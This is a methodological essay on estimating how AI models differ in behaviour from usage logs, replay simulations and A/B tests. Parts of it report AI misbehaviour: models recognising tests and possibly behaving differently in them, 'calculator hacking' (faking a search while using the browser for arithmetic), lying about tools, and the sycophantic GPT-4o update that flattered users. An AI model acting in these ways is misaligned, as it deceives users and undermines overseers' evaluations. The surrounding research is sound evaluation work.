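The current model can't change a message that the user wrote before it replied, so an analyst can use such messages to look for missing confounders. The analyst sets aside one label, such as the friendliness of the first message, adjusts for everything else, and compares that label between the two models' users. The model's true effect on the label is zero, so a gap too large to be chance means the two groups of users still differ after the adjustment. The analyst has to leave the label out of the adjustment during the test, because adjusting for it would close the gap automatically.

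With 100,000 conversations per model, even a trivial gap between the models' users will be statistically significant, so its size matters more. Suppose that after an initial adjustment, Sonnet's users are still 0.10 standard deviations friendlier in their first messages, and each standard deviation of friendliness raises the warmth of replies by 0.3. The remaining difference would add about 0.03 to Sonnet's apparent warmth. The analyst can remove most of that by including friendliness again in the final adjustment, but the gap also suggests that users may differ in ways that no label records.

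Conversations from before a model's release can serve as another placebo test. Nobody outside early testing could use Opus 4.7 before April 16, 2026. An analyst could take people who were using Opus 4.6 in March and compare the March replies of those who later moved to 4.7 with the March replies of those who stayed. If, after adjustment, the future movers were already getting more cautious replies, Opus 4.7 can't be the reason.

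Passing either test is only moderately reassuring. Two groups could write equally friendly openings and still differ in how much they confide later.

The placebo can also detect label leakage. The labeller rates users' first messages twice, once alone and once with the full transcript. If the ratings differ between models only when the labeller sees the full transcript, the replies are influencing the labels.

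### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Some confounders will always be missing from the logs, so the analyst should calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain the result. In a linear regression, the bias from a hidden trait is γ × Δ, where γ is the trait's effect on the outcome and Δ is how much more common the trait is among one AI model's users than the other's, after adjustment.

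Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ by 0.38 standard deviations on deference and caution. If wary users made up 30 percentage points more of Opus's conversations, they would have to receive replies 0.38 / 0.30 = 1.27 standard deviations more cautious than other users do to explain the whole gap, which is hard to believe. A trait that differed more between the two models' users, as subscription plan might, could explain the gap with a weaker effect on replies.

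Without a particular trait in mind, the analyst can ask what share of the remaining variation a confounder would have to explain, assuming it explains the same share of which model people use and of the outcome. For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by d standard deviations, the required share is roughly

½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f = d/2

This is 17% for the gap of 0.38, but only 2.5% for the gap of 0.05 between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the same axis. Whether 17% is a lot depends on how much the measured covariates explain. If the task in the first message explains 5% of each, a hidden confounder would have to be more than three times as strong as the task, by this measure, to eliminate the first gap, while one half as strong as the task could eliminate the second.

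### Comparing people with themselves

Many people use more than one model. An analyst can average an outcome over each person's conversations with model A and with model B, take the difference, and average the differences across people. This removes the influence of everything that stays constant about a person, including unmeasured traits.

Comparing the same person's conversations with two models doesn't remove the reasons they had for choosing one model today and the other yesterday. If someone keeps Opus for hard problems, that person's conversations will differ between the models even if the models behave identically, so the analyst still has to adjust for the first message. Habits and memory can also carry over from one model to the other. The estimate also applies only to people who use both models, who may be unusually demanding.

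*Claude Code EAP Report*, written by a participant in an early access programme, compares one person's programming sessions with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The author calls the design confounded and presents the interpretation as a hypothesis. Several early findings weakened or reversed when more direct measures became available. One person's work can change a lot between two periods, and more sessions from the same person wouldn't separate the effect of a new model from that of a new project.

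### Changes of default model

A new default moves many people to a new model on a date they didn't choose, so the model they use depends less on their needs. Anthropic's *Week 16 · April 13–17, 2026* (2026) records that Opus 4.7 became the default in Claude Code on the Max and Team Premium plans. People on other plans could serve as a comparison group.

The usual method is difference-in-differences:

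effect of the new default = (change in average outcome where the default changed) − (change over the same period where it didn't)

Suppose average caution rises from 0.00 to 0.20 on the plans with the new default, and from 0.02 to 0.07 on the others. The estimate is the difference between the two increases, 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. Permanent differences between the plans' users cancel out, as does anything that affects everyone equally, such as a holiday.

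That 0.15 is the effect of changing the default, which some people will have ignored. If use of the new model rose by 70 percentage points on the first group of plans and by 10 on the others, the default moved an extra 60% of conversations to the new model. Dividing 0.15 by 0.60 gives 0.25 as the effect of the model itself. The division is valid only if the default affects caution solely by changing which model people use, and if the model's effect is similar in both groups.

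Difference-in-differences relies mainly on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the default had stayed the same. The analyst can't observe this, but can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier weeks. The mix of users in each group must also stay stable, apart from changes that affect both groups equally.

The April changes to Claude Code show how difference-in-differences can succeed or fail. On the day Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic also added the instruction capping the length of replies. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the instruction's effect to the new model. But the instruction also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so difference-in-differences would subtract its effect if it affected both groups equally. The higher default level of reasoning applied only to Opus 4.7, so its effect would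 remain in the estimate. The baseline is also short. On April 10, Anthropic fixed the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, so April 11 to 15 are the only full normal days before the launch.

The mix of users can also change around a release. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) uses conversations from February 5 to 12, just as Opus 4.6 came out. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations since the previous report, while personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. Some students were on holiday, and a Super Bowl advertising campaign had brought in many new users. Coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries on academic break and by 5 where terms were active. Subtracting the second fall from the first (difference-in-differences) gives 7 points due to the breaks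 in the countries that had them. The other 5 points of the fall in those countries had some other cause.

New users can also distort the baseline. According to Latent Space, an AI newsletter, the longest uninterrupted runs in Claude Code grew from about 25 minutes in September to over 45 in January. They dipped as the number of users suddenly doubled, then recovered when Opus 4.6 came out. If the newcomers caused the dip, some of the recovery may have come from their gaining experience rather than from the new model. Following the same accounts through the release would keep later arrivals out of the comparison, although recent joiners would still be learning.

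Augment Code's *Opus 4.7 is now the default in Augment* (2026) announced the same switch in another company's programming tool on April 16, but existing threads kept their old model. Comparing new threads with old ones on April 17 would therefore compare new tasks with tasks already under way. A better comparison would use the first replies in threads started just before and just after the switch. However, Augment also halved the price of Opus 4.7 until the end of April, which may have changed who used it and for what.

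Companies can provide a comparison group too. Anthropic's *Set a default model for your organization* explains that administrators can choose a default that updates with each release or one that stays fixed. Companies that want a fixed model probably differ from the rest, but difference-in-differences can still work if the two groups were following the same trend. The approach won't work for Anthropic's newer Fable models in Claude Code, because they aren't the default on any plan, so everyone who uses them has chosen to.

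### METR's analysis of conversations around a release

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its usage data. One group, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations in April and May, a period chosen to span a model release. Anthropic doesn't name the release, though Opus 4.7 would fit. The conversations came from people on individual plans who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

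METR took Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI and compared them with how long the tasks took with different Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), preliminary findings indicate that newer models speed up work significantly more than older ones. The article gives no figure, and METR had not published its full analysis by the start of December 2026.

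METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an earlier study, defines a similar measure as the estimated time without AI divided by the estimated time with it. This ratio can rise after a release even if the new model is no faster than the old one. Suppose both models cut two-hour tasks to one hour and eight-hour tasks to two hours. The ratio is 2 for the small tasks and 4 for the large ones. If people bring mostly small tasks before the release and mostly large ones afterwards, the average ratio rises.

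If the new model's reputation led people to attempt larger projects, whether that change counts as an effect of the release depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. It counts if the analyst is estimating how the release affected people's work. To estimate how much faster the new model is at the same task, the analyst has to adjust for the task as the first message describes it.

Claude's time estimates might also depend on what the model did, since a model that writes more code and tests could make the same request look like a bigger job. METR found that Claude's estimates correlated with the times developers took in an earlier study, which suggests the estimates are informative. But estimates can correlate well with the true times and still be too high for one model. Estimating the time from the user's first message alone would avoid this bias.

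METR had access only to tallies and descriptions of groups, not to individual conversations, and Anthropic says it would need to revisit its privacy rules before supporting research that follows people over time. That rules out comparing people with themselves. Difference-in-differences would still be possible because it needs only four averages, and Anthropic could report the average outcome by plan and week without revealing anyone's conversation.

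METR has since avoided the problem of changing tasks by assigning people at random. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours on the same task.

### When people switch models mid-conversation

The discussion so far assumes that each conversation uses one model. If a user switches partway through, the first model's replies affect the user's message before the switch, and that message in turn affects which model the user chooses next. Another group in Anthropic's pilot, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, found that people push back more in conversations where Claude refuses or disagrees. Someone who has just pushed back may well try another model.

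Suppose 200 people start with model A, and its first reply frustrates 100 of them. Of the frustrated people, 80 switch to model B for the second reply. Of the other 100, 20 switch. In the second reply, both models apologize to 50% of frustrated people and 10% of the others. Model B therefore apologizes to 42 of the 100 people who switched (40 + 2), and A to 18 of the 100 who stayed (10 + 8). A comparison that ignores frustration makes B look far more apologetic than A because more of the people B replied to were frustrated.

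Adjusting for frustration corrects that comparison but biases the comparison between using A throughout and using B throughout. Suppose another 200 people start with B, and its first reply frustrates only 50 of them. Using A throughout leads to apologies for 30% of people (50% of the frustrated half and 10% of the other half), and using B throughout leads to apologies for 20%. The 10-point difference is a real effect of the first model, because A's first reply frustrates more people than B's. Comparing only equally frustrated people would reduce that difference to zero.

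A marginal structural model handles both. The analyst estimates the probability of each model choice given everything recorded up to that moment, then weights each conversation by one over the product of those probabilities. Among people who started with A, frustrated switchers count 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times and calm switchers count 1 / 0.2 = 5 times. After weighting, those who switched represent 100 frustrated and 100 calm people, and so do those who stayed. Both groups have an apology rate of 30%, so the false difference disappears. The analyst then relates apologies to the sequence of models in the weighted data without adjusting for frustration, so the estimate keeps the 10-point effect of using A throughout.

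The method needs a record of everything that influences both the decision to switch and the later replies. Someone may switch out of an annoyance that appears only in their later messages, and weights based on the earlier text can't fully account for it. The method also needs overlap at every choice, meaning that similar users must have some chance of choosing each option. Even when they do, rare choices can produce extreme weights. The weights multiply across choices, so someone who twice makes a choice that only 2% of similar users make counts 2,500 times. Multiplying each user's weight by the overall probability of their sequence of models makes the weights less extreme but doesn't fully solve the problem.

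### Estimating a direct effect

Sequential g-estimation can recover model A's direct effect of 0.10 in the earlier numerical example. The total effect was 0.25, and a regression that included how much the user confides (M) but not the user's openness (U) gave −0.05.

If the analyst has measured U, the method works in two stages:

1. Regress warmth on the model, M and U. The coefficient on M is 0.30.
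2. Subtract 0.30M from each conversation's warmth, then compare the models' averages on what remains.

Model A raises M by 0.50 on average, so the subtraction removes 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 from the total effect of 0.25, leaving 0.10, the correct direct effect. The second stage doesn't adjust for U, because the coin toss has already balanced it. In ordinary logs, the second stage would adjust for the first message and account data.

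An ordinary regression with U would also have given 0.10. The two-stage method becomes useful when the model affects one of the common causes of M and the outcome. Suppose model A's first reply leads users to give 0.40 more units of practical detail, and each unit both encourages confiding and adds 0.20 to warmth directly. The effect that doesn't pass through confiding is now 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.18. A single regression that adjusts for detail gives 0.10, because it removes the part of the effect that runs through detail. Sequential g-estimation includes detail in the first stage to estimate the coefficient on M correctly. It then subtracts only 0.30M from warmth, which keeps the effect through detail, so it recovers the 0.18.

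This method can't correct for leaving out openness (U). Without openness, the first stage in the original example gives M a coefficient of 0.60 instead of 0.30. Subtracting 0.60M leaves 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, the same wrong answer as before. The simple version also assumes that confiding has the same effect on both models. If the effect is larger for one model, the analyst must include that difference in the first stage and state the level of confiding at which the comparison holds.

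### Correcting for the labeller's errors

All these methods assume the labels are correct, but even fairly accurate labels can lead to misleading results. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were right 90% of the time produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The intervals accounted for sampling noise but not for the labeller's systematic errors.

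Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, uses a random subset that people label by hand. Each conversation gets a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R/π)(H − g)

The corrected label is g + (R/π)(H − g), where g is a prediction of the human label from the machine label and other data, H is the human label, R is 1 if someone checked the conversation and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of a check. If π is 0.01, each checked conversation stands for 100, so the prediction's error on it counts 100 times. With a prediction of 0.8 and a human label of 1, the corrected label is 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 20.8. That looks absurd on its own, but the average over many conversations is right even if g is a poor prediction. This is the doubly robust method again, except that the analyst chooses the probabilities instead of estimating them.

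In the Hindi example from the section on languages, the two models were truly warm in 40% and 50% of replies, but the labeller's rates were 44% and 50%. Human checkers reviewing a random subset of replies would find that the labeller's rate was about four points too high for the first model and about right for the second. Subtracting those errors restores the true gap of ten points.

The number of human checks limits the precision, however many conversations the machine labels. The labeller in that example is wrong about 20% of the time, so with 1,000 checks per model, this simple correction would give the gap a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point would take about 16,000 checks per model. Better predictions improve the precision. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the labeller's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, can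 affect the correction's efficiency.

Egami and colleagues tested their correction method on 18 datasets. In one, a language model identified misinformation with 77.6% accuracy, and its labels alone misestimated the share of misinformation by 9 percentage points. With 100 human labels, the correction reduced the average bias to zero. The typical error of a single estimate was still 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that such corrections reduce false findings but don't explicitly control the risk of missing real ones.

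The original method corrects for labeling errors in outcomes, but the labels for the first message are covariates. Errors in them leave some of the difference between users unadjusted. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), the method's software package, dsl, can correct for errors in both outcomes and covariates.

Human checkers also disagree, especially about qualities like warmth. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to cases where ordinary checkers label the subset and an expert reviews a random part of it. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, as long as the ordinary labels contained useful information. The accuracy of the result still depends on how good the expert's idea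 of warmth is.

Automatic records can substitute for human checks of some labels, though no such records exist for warmth or caution. Anthropic, for example, compared labels for Claude Code sessions with its usage records and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code.

The hardest condition to meet may be the random subset. Every conversation in the population must have a known, nonzero chance of being checked by a human. To protect privacy, Anthropic's analysis tool doesn't let anyone read the conversations, including Anthropic's staff. The outside researchers in the 2026 pilot tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection, where they could read the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Conversations that users send in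 as feedback don't meet the condition either, because users who send nothing have no chance of being checked. A developer could instead ask a random sample of users for permission to read their conversations, but the correction would then strictly apply only to the kind of users who agree.

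## Replaying conversations and assigning models at random

A developer, unlike an analyst with only logs, can replay stored messages to a model that never received them and can assign users to models at random. Replay compares two models on identical text, so differences between users can't affect the result, but the users can't react to the new replies. Random assignment lets them react, and the two groups differ only by chance.

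### How deployment simulation works

Before releasing a model, OpenAI uses replay to forecast how it will behave. It announced this method, which it calls deployment simulation, in June 2026. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, deletes everything after each chosen message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or producing disallowed sexual content. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model to test how accurate the forecast was.

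*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports results from about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample excludes Enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

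Real conversations have an advantage over prepared test questions because models often recognize tests and may behave differently in them. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real conversations, the model classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and nearly all of the prepared test questions as tests.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation predicted the direction of changes in misbehaviour more often than OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour that both methods can measure became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the usual test in seven (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no violations by any model and so predicted no change.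 Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the usual test in seven out of ten. Missing extremism altogether is a real weakness of the usual test, but the simulation's lead in the other categories is modest.

Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others whichever model people use. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast instead gives about 0.87.

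The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did, but the result did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The average had slightly favoured the simulation until the researchers corrected a copying error, which changed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from 74 to 268 per 100,000 replies.

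Many rates hardly changed between the two models, so a forecast of "no change" was hard to beat. The simulation came closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine where it changed by less. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation had predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled. Replay was better at discovering this behaviour than at measuring it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running an automated search through simulated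 GPT-5.1 replies. Running the same search before the release would have warned OpenAI.

The median error was much smaller, a factor of 1.5. Even that would be too large for comparing expressed values, where 40% of one model's replies might be warm and 44% of another's. An analyst can do better by replaying the same prefixes with both models and comparing the two sets of simulated replies. Any simulation flaw that affects both models equally then cancels out, which it doesn't when the analyst compares one model's simulated replies with another's real ones.

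### Where the errors came from

The simulation can go wrong because its prefixes differ from the ones the new model will actually receive, or because its software and tools differ from those of the real product. To separate the two, the researchers compared three rates for GPT-5.4. Let r(5.4→5.2) be its rate of some misbehaviour when it answers GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4→5.4) its rate when it answers prefixes from its own deployment, and r(5.4) its rate in real use. The forecast is r(5.4→5.2), and its error splits into two factors:

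r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)]

The first factor compares real and simulated replies by the same model to the same kind of prefix, so it measures the error due to the simulated environment. In the second, only the prefixes differ. Suppose GPT-5.4's simulated rate is 12 per 100,000 on GPT-5.2's prefixes and 8 on its own, and its rate in real use is 16. The environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the prefixes make it too high by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

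In OpenAI's data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the prefixes can explain at most that much of the calculator hacking error, and the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was running GPT-5.4 through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

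Tool responses are harder to reproduce, because a web page or a file may have changed since the original conversation. For programming agents, OpenAI had another model simulate these responses. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrong 11.6% of the time. Once the simulating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses, the judge chose wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

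The small error from prefixes is encouraging for replay in general, but it could result from several effects that offset each other. GPT-5.4's prefixes came from a later period, perhaps from different users, and contained GPT-5.4's own earlier replies. Warmth may also depend more on the tone of earlier replies than most of the 20 misbehaviours do.

The researchers also tracked the rates week by week. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes between models exceeded the largest variations within a deployment. They warn that system prompt updates and other adjustments during a deployment confound this analysis. Whatever causes the variation, an analyst who compares one week of the old model's logs with one week of the new model's could easily mistake it for an effect of the new weights. Replaying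 the same prefixes with both models, under the same system prompt, avoids this.

Outside researchers can use replay too. OpenAI tried it with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, and they correctly ranked two models 63.9% of the time.

### Histories that another model helped write

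Replay measures Y(A, h) − Y(B, h), the difference between the two models' next replies to a prefix h, and averages it over the prefixes in the log. The earlier replies in each prefix came from the old model, and the user wrote every message after the first in response to them. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays conversations to test how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. It likewise defines its effects as conditional on the recorded user messages, so they exclude any effect that works through later changes in what users write.

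Suppose the old model makes a mistake in 10% of its replies, users always complain, and both models always apologize after a complaint. Replay would give an apology rate of 10% for the new model. If the new model makes half as many mistakes, its real rate will be 5%. Replay correctly shows that both models handle complaints identically, but it misses the drop in apologies that results from fewer mistakes.

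The earlier replies in a conversation also affect how well a model continues it. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, tested this with role-play, in which a chatbot acts as a fictional character. They took five real conversations, kept every user message, and wrote a vivid and a dull version of the character's earlier lines, with the same plot. Each of four models then wrote the next reply at 20 points in every conversation. On a five-point quality scale, the replies averaged 4.64 after the vivid lines and 4.30 after the dull ones, which is 0.21 above and 0.13 below the average for the original history. Comparing vivid with dull is fairer than comparing either with the original, because the original average comes from one shared set of replies rather than from replies by each of the four models.

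The history also changed the comparison between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.37 points below GPT-5.1 after the vivid lines and 0.84 below after the dull ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks, but they were only 0.01 apart after the dull lines, so the swap could easily be due to chance.

A model can influence the results of a replayed conversation even when its own replies are removed. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of requirements that change during a conversation with a simulated user. When one model passed and another failed, the failing model was given the user messages from the successful conversation. It wrote all its own replies, yet 45.8% of the failures became passes. When the passing model was given the user messages from the failed conversation, 54.2% of passes became failures. These figures rose to 62.5% and 60.4%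 when the models also received each other's replies. Reusing a model's own stored conversations changed at most 3.6% of results.

These cases were chosen because the models disagreed, so the history could matter more than it usually would. In a broader sample of 200 cases, the pass rate was 36.5% in live conversations, 35.0% with replayed user messages and 32.5% with whole replayed histories. Replay may therefore give a roughly correct average even if it gets many individual conversations wrong.

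Replay tends to make models look alike when they imitate the style of the replies they inherit. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models use software functions in conversation, lists a similar problem among its limitations: a model can pick up the style of the supplied correct answers, which inflates its scores on later turns. Using conversation histories from both models' logs doesn't restore the true difference, because each model still shifts towards the other's style when continuing the other's conversations.

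Some messages don't depend on what came before. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined 50 follow-up messages that models had answered better without seeing their own earlier replies. Many had instructions concrete enough to answer from scratch. The sample included only messages where leaving out the replies had helped, so it doesn't show how common self-contained messages are. But an analyst could replay self-contained messages without the old replies and check whether the difference between the models changes.

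### First messages, later turns or simulated users

If only first messages are replayed, neither model has to continue a conversation that another model helped write. Both start from the same point, apart from any saved memory. For the first reply, the total effect and the direct effect are also the same, because the user hasn't had a chance to react. However, this method can miss warmth or caution that may emerge only later, for instance when a user disagrees or starts to confide.

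Replaying later turns covers those situations but makes the sample harder to interpret. OpenAI picks user messages at random, so a conversation with 20 messages is 20 times as likely to contribute as one with a single message. The result describes the average reply, which suits a forecast of how often a misbehaviour will occur. To describe the average conversation, the analyst must weight each message by one divided by the number of messages in its conversation. Weighting can't restore messages that users never wrote. If the old model's refusals made people leave, the log contains no later turns from them, even though they might have continued with the new model.

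A third option is to let each model continue the conversation with a simulated user, so that the history contains that model's own replies and the simulated user's reactions to them. This would measure the total effect if simulated users reacted as people do.

The evidence on whether simulated users can stand in for people is mixed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar in style and rarely frustrated, and the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. This bias would cancel out in a comparison of two models if it favoured both equally. But a simulated user who never gets annoyed can't reveal that one model annoys people more, so simulation could hide the differences in users' reactions that it is supposed to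 capture. *SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulators given detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants.

Training a simulator on a real person's messages makes it more convincing. In the role-play study, Zhu and colleagues trained one simulator for each of five volunteers, using about 800 of that person's messages. Given the person's real next message and the simulator's, a judge model picked the simulator's as the real one 56% of the time, compared with 24% for a general-purpose model given a written profile of the person. However, all five volunteers had been chatting with the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the simulators learned how they respond to that model. Comparing models also requires predicting how they would respond to a different one.

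*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* acknowledges that replaying a single reply may miss how users and the model adapt to each other. It reports, without giving figures, that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. This is plausible for rare misbehaviours, because the largest errors there came from the environment, which extra turns wouldn't fix. The result is little evidence about warmth, which users and models may reinforce in each other over many turns.

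### Letting chance choose the model

Random assignment, which technology companies call A/B testing, measures the total effect with real users. The developer's software randomly gives each person one of two models, and the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the effect without any adjustment. But if users can see the model's name, their expectations of it become part of the effect.

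The software can randomly assign a model to each user or to each conversation. Assigning by conversation requires fewer people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a developer needs about 6,300 independent conversations with each model. With assignment by user, all of a person's conversations are with one model, and they tend to resemble each other. If each person has ten conversations with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the developer needs 3.7 times as many conversations, or about 2,300 people per model.

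Assigning by conversation has the drawback that memory and habits carry over from one model to the other. With a coin toss for each conversation, everyone's past chats are an even mix of A and B. If memory pulls replies a quarter of the way towards the style of past chats, as in the earlier example, a true gap of 0.40 would be measured as 0.30 for the whole test. Assigning by user also gives 0.30 in the first days, when everyone's memory still comes from the old model, but the measured gap grows to 0.40 as new chats replace the old ones. Assigning by user therefore comes closer to what happens after a release, provided the test lasts long enough.

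### Users who switch or leave

People may switch away from the model they were assigned. Suppose a developer assigns 1,000 users to model A and 1,000 to model B, and 200 in each group ask about risky subjects. A is cautious with 70% of those people and B with 50%, and both are cautious with 10% of everyone else. After one frustrating conversation, 100 of the 200 people in group A who ask about risky subjects switch to B. The developer then measures everyone's next conversation.

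Grouping those conversations by the model that people actually used makes A look less cautious than B, although A is the more cautious model. A is cautious with 70 of its remaining 100 risky users and 80 of its 800 other users, or 150 out of 900 (17%). B is cautious with 230 out of 1,100 (21%), and its rate is higher because half of A's risky users switched to it. Grouping by assignment keeps the two groups comparable. Of the 1,000 people assigned to A, including those who switched, 200 get a cautious reply, compared with 180 of the 1,000 assigned to B.

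The resulting difference of 2 percentage points is the effect of being given A, which is what a developer choosing a default model needs to know. If nobody had been able to switch, the difference would have been 4 points. Dividing the 2 points by the 90% of group A who stayed gives 2.2, but that is the effect only among people who stay with A, who ask fewer risky questions than average. A developer who wants to estimate the 4-point difference could replay everyone's first messages with both models.

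Other users stop using the product altogether, so they have no later conversations to label. If A drives away the people it frustrates, comparing the remaining conversations has the same problem as filtering. One solution is to assign the model at random when a user sends the first message of a conversation, and to compare only first replies.

### Information from before the coin toss

Adjustment is still useful in an experiment because it makes the estimate more precise. If users' average caution score from the month before explains 30% of the variation in the outcome, adjusting for it reduces the number of users needed for the same precision by 30%. Earlier records can also show whether the effect differs between kinds of user, such as those who often write about their health.

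Covariates must be recorded before the random assignment, which may happen well before the conversation. If the software assigned someone to model A three weeks ago, the first message they write today may reflect three weeks of using A, so it is a post-treatment variable. The same message would be a safe covariate if the software had randomly assigned a model again for today's conversation.

Records may not show how lonely a person feels, so a researcher may want to ask users. Asking after the conversation risks post-treatment bias, since the model may have changed the answer. Asking beforehand risks priming, where the question itself changes how people respond. Someone who has just answered questions about loneliness may go on to write about it. The two randomly assigned groups remain comparable, but the estimate then describes people who have just thought about being lonely.

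Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, work out how much each kind of bias can distort an estimate. Their example is an experiment in Kenya by Horowitz and Klaus, who tested whether a politician's appeal about land rights won more support from people who felt insecure about their land. Half of the 375 people, chosen at random, answered the question about their own land before the speech, and the other half answered it afterward. Simple estimates suggested that the appeal's effect was 25 to 50 percentage points larger among people who felt insecure about their land.

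Suppose the early question can change people's support for the politician in only one direction, and changes it for at most a share θ of each group. If the measured difference between insecure and secure people is δ, the true one lies between δ − 2θ and δ + 2θ. A measured difference of 40 points therefore guarantees that the true one is positive only if the question changed the answers of fewer than 20% of people, and the threshold for the Kenyan result was about the same. Asking afterwards was riskier, because the true difference could have been zero if the speech or the timing of the question changed whether just 7% of people reported feeling insecure. Both thresholds ignore sampling error, which already left the result in doubt.

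Blackwell and colleagues cite two studies that found little sign of priming in other survey experiments, but they treat its absence as an assumption researchers must defend. They recommend using information collected without asking participants questions, or a survey from well before the experiment. Chat developers often have the first kind of information, because a user's past conversations may show what they care about.

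### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A valid experiment can still lead to a bad decision if it measures the wrong outcome. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had tested the update on a small number of users in an A/B test before the launch. The test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, and the results were good.

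Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with employees. The A/B test included several candidate versions. Users preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The company released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users.

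Neither account suggests that the randomization failed. People probably did like HH's answers more, and HH probably did bring them back more often. But none of the measures showed whether people liked an answer because it was helpful or because it was flattering. OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals and that it had no test for sycophancy before launch. It had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training. In the A/B test, OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by a measure it had trained the model to raise, so good ratings were weak evidence that the training had gone well.

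Labelling the conversations in the A/B test could have revealed the problem. If a labeller had recorded how often each version praised a weak plan or challenged a false belief, random assignment would have made the estimated difference between versions unbiased too, apart from labelling errors. But someone would have had to think of measuring these behaviours, or search the replies for unexpected changes, as OpenAI's deployment simulation now does.

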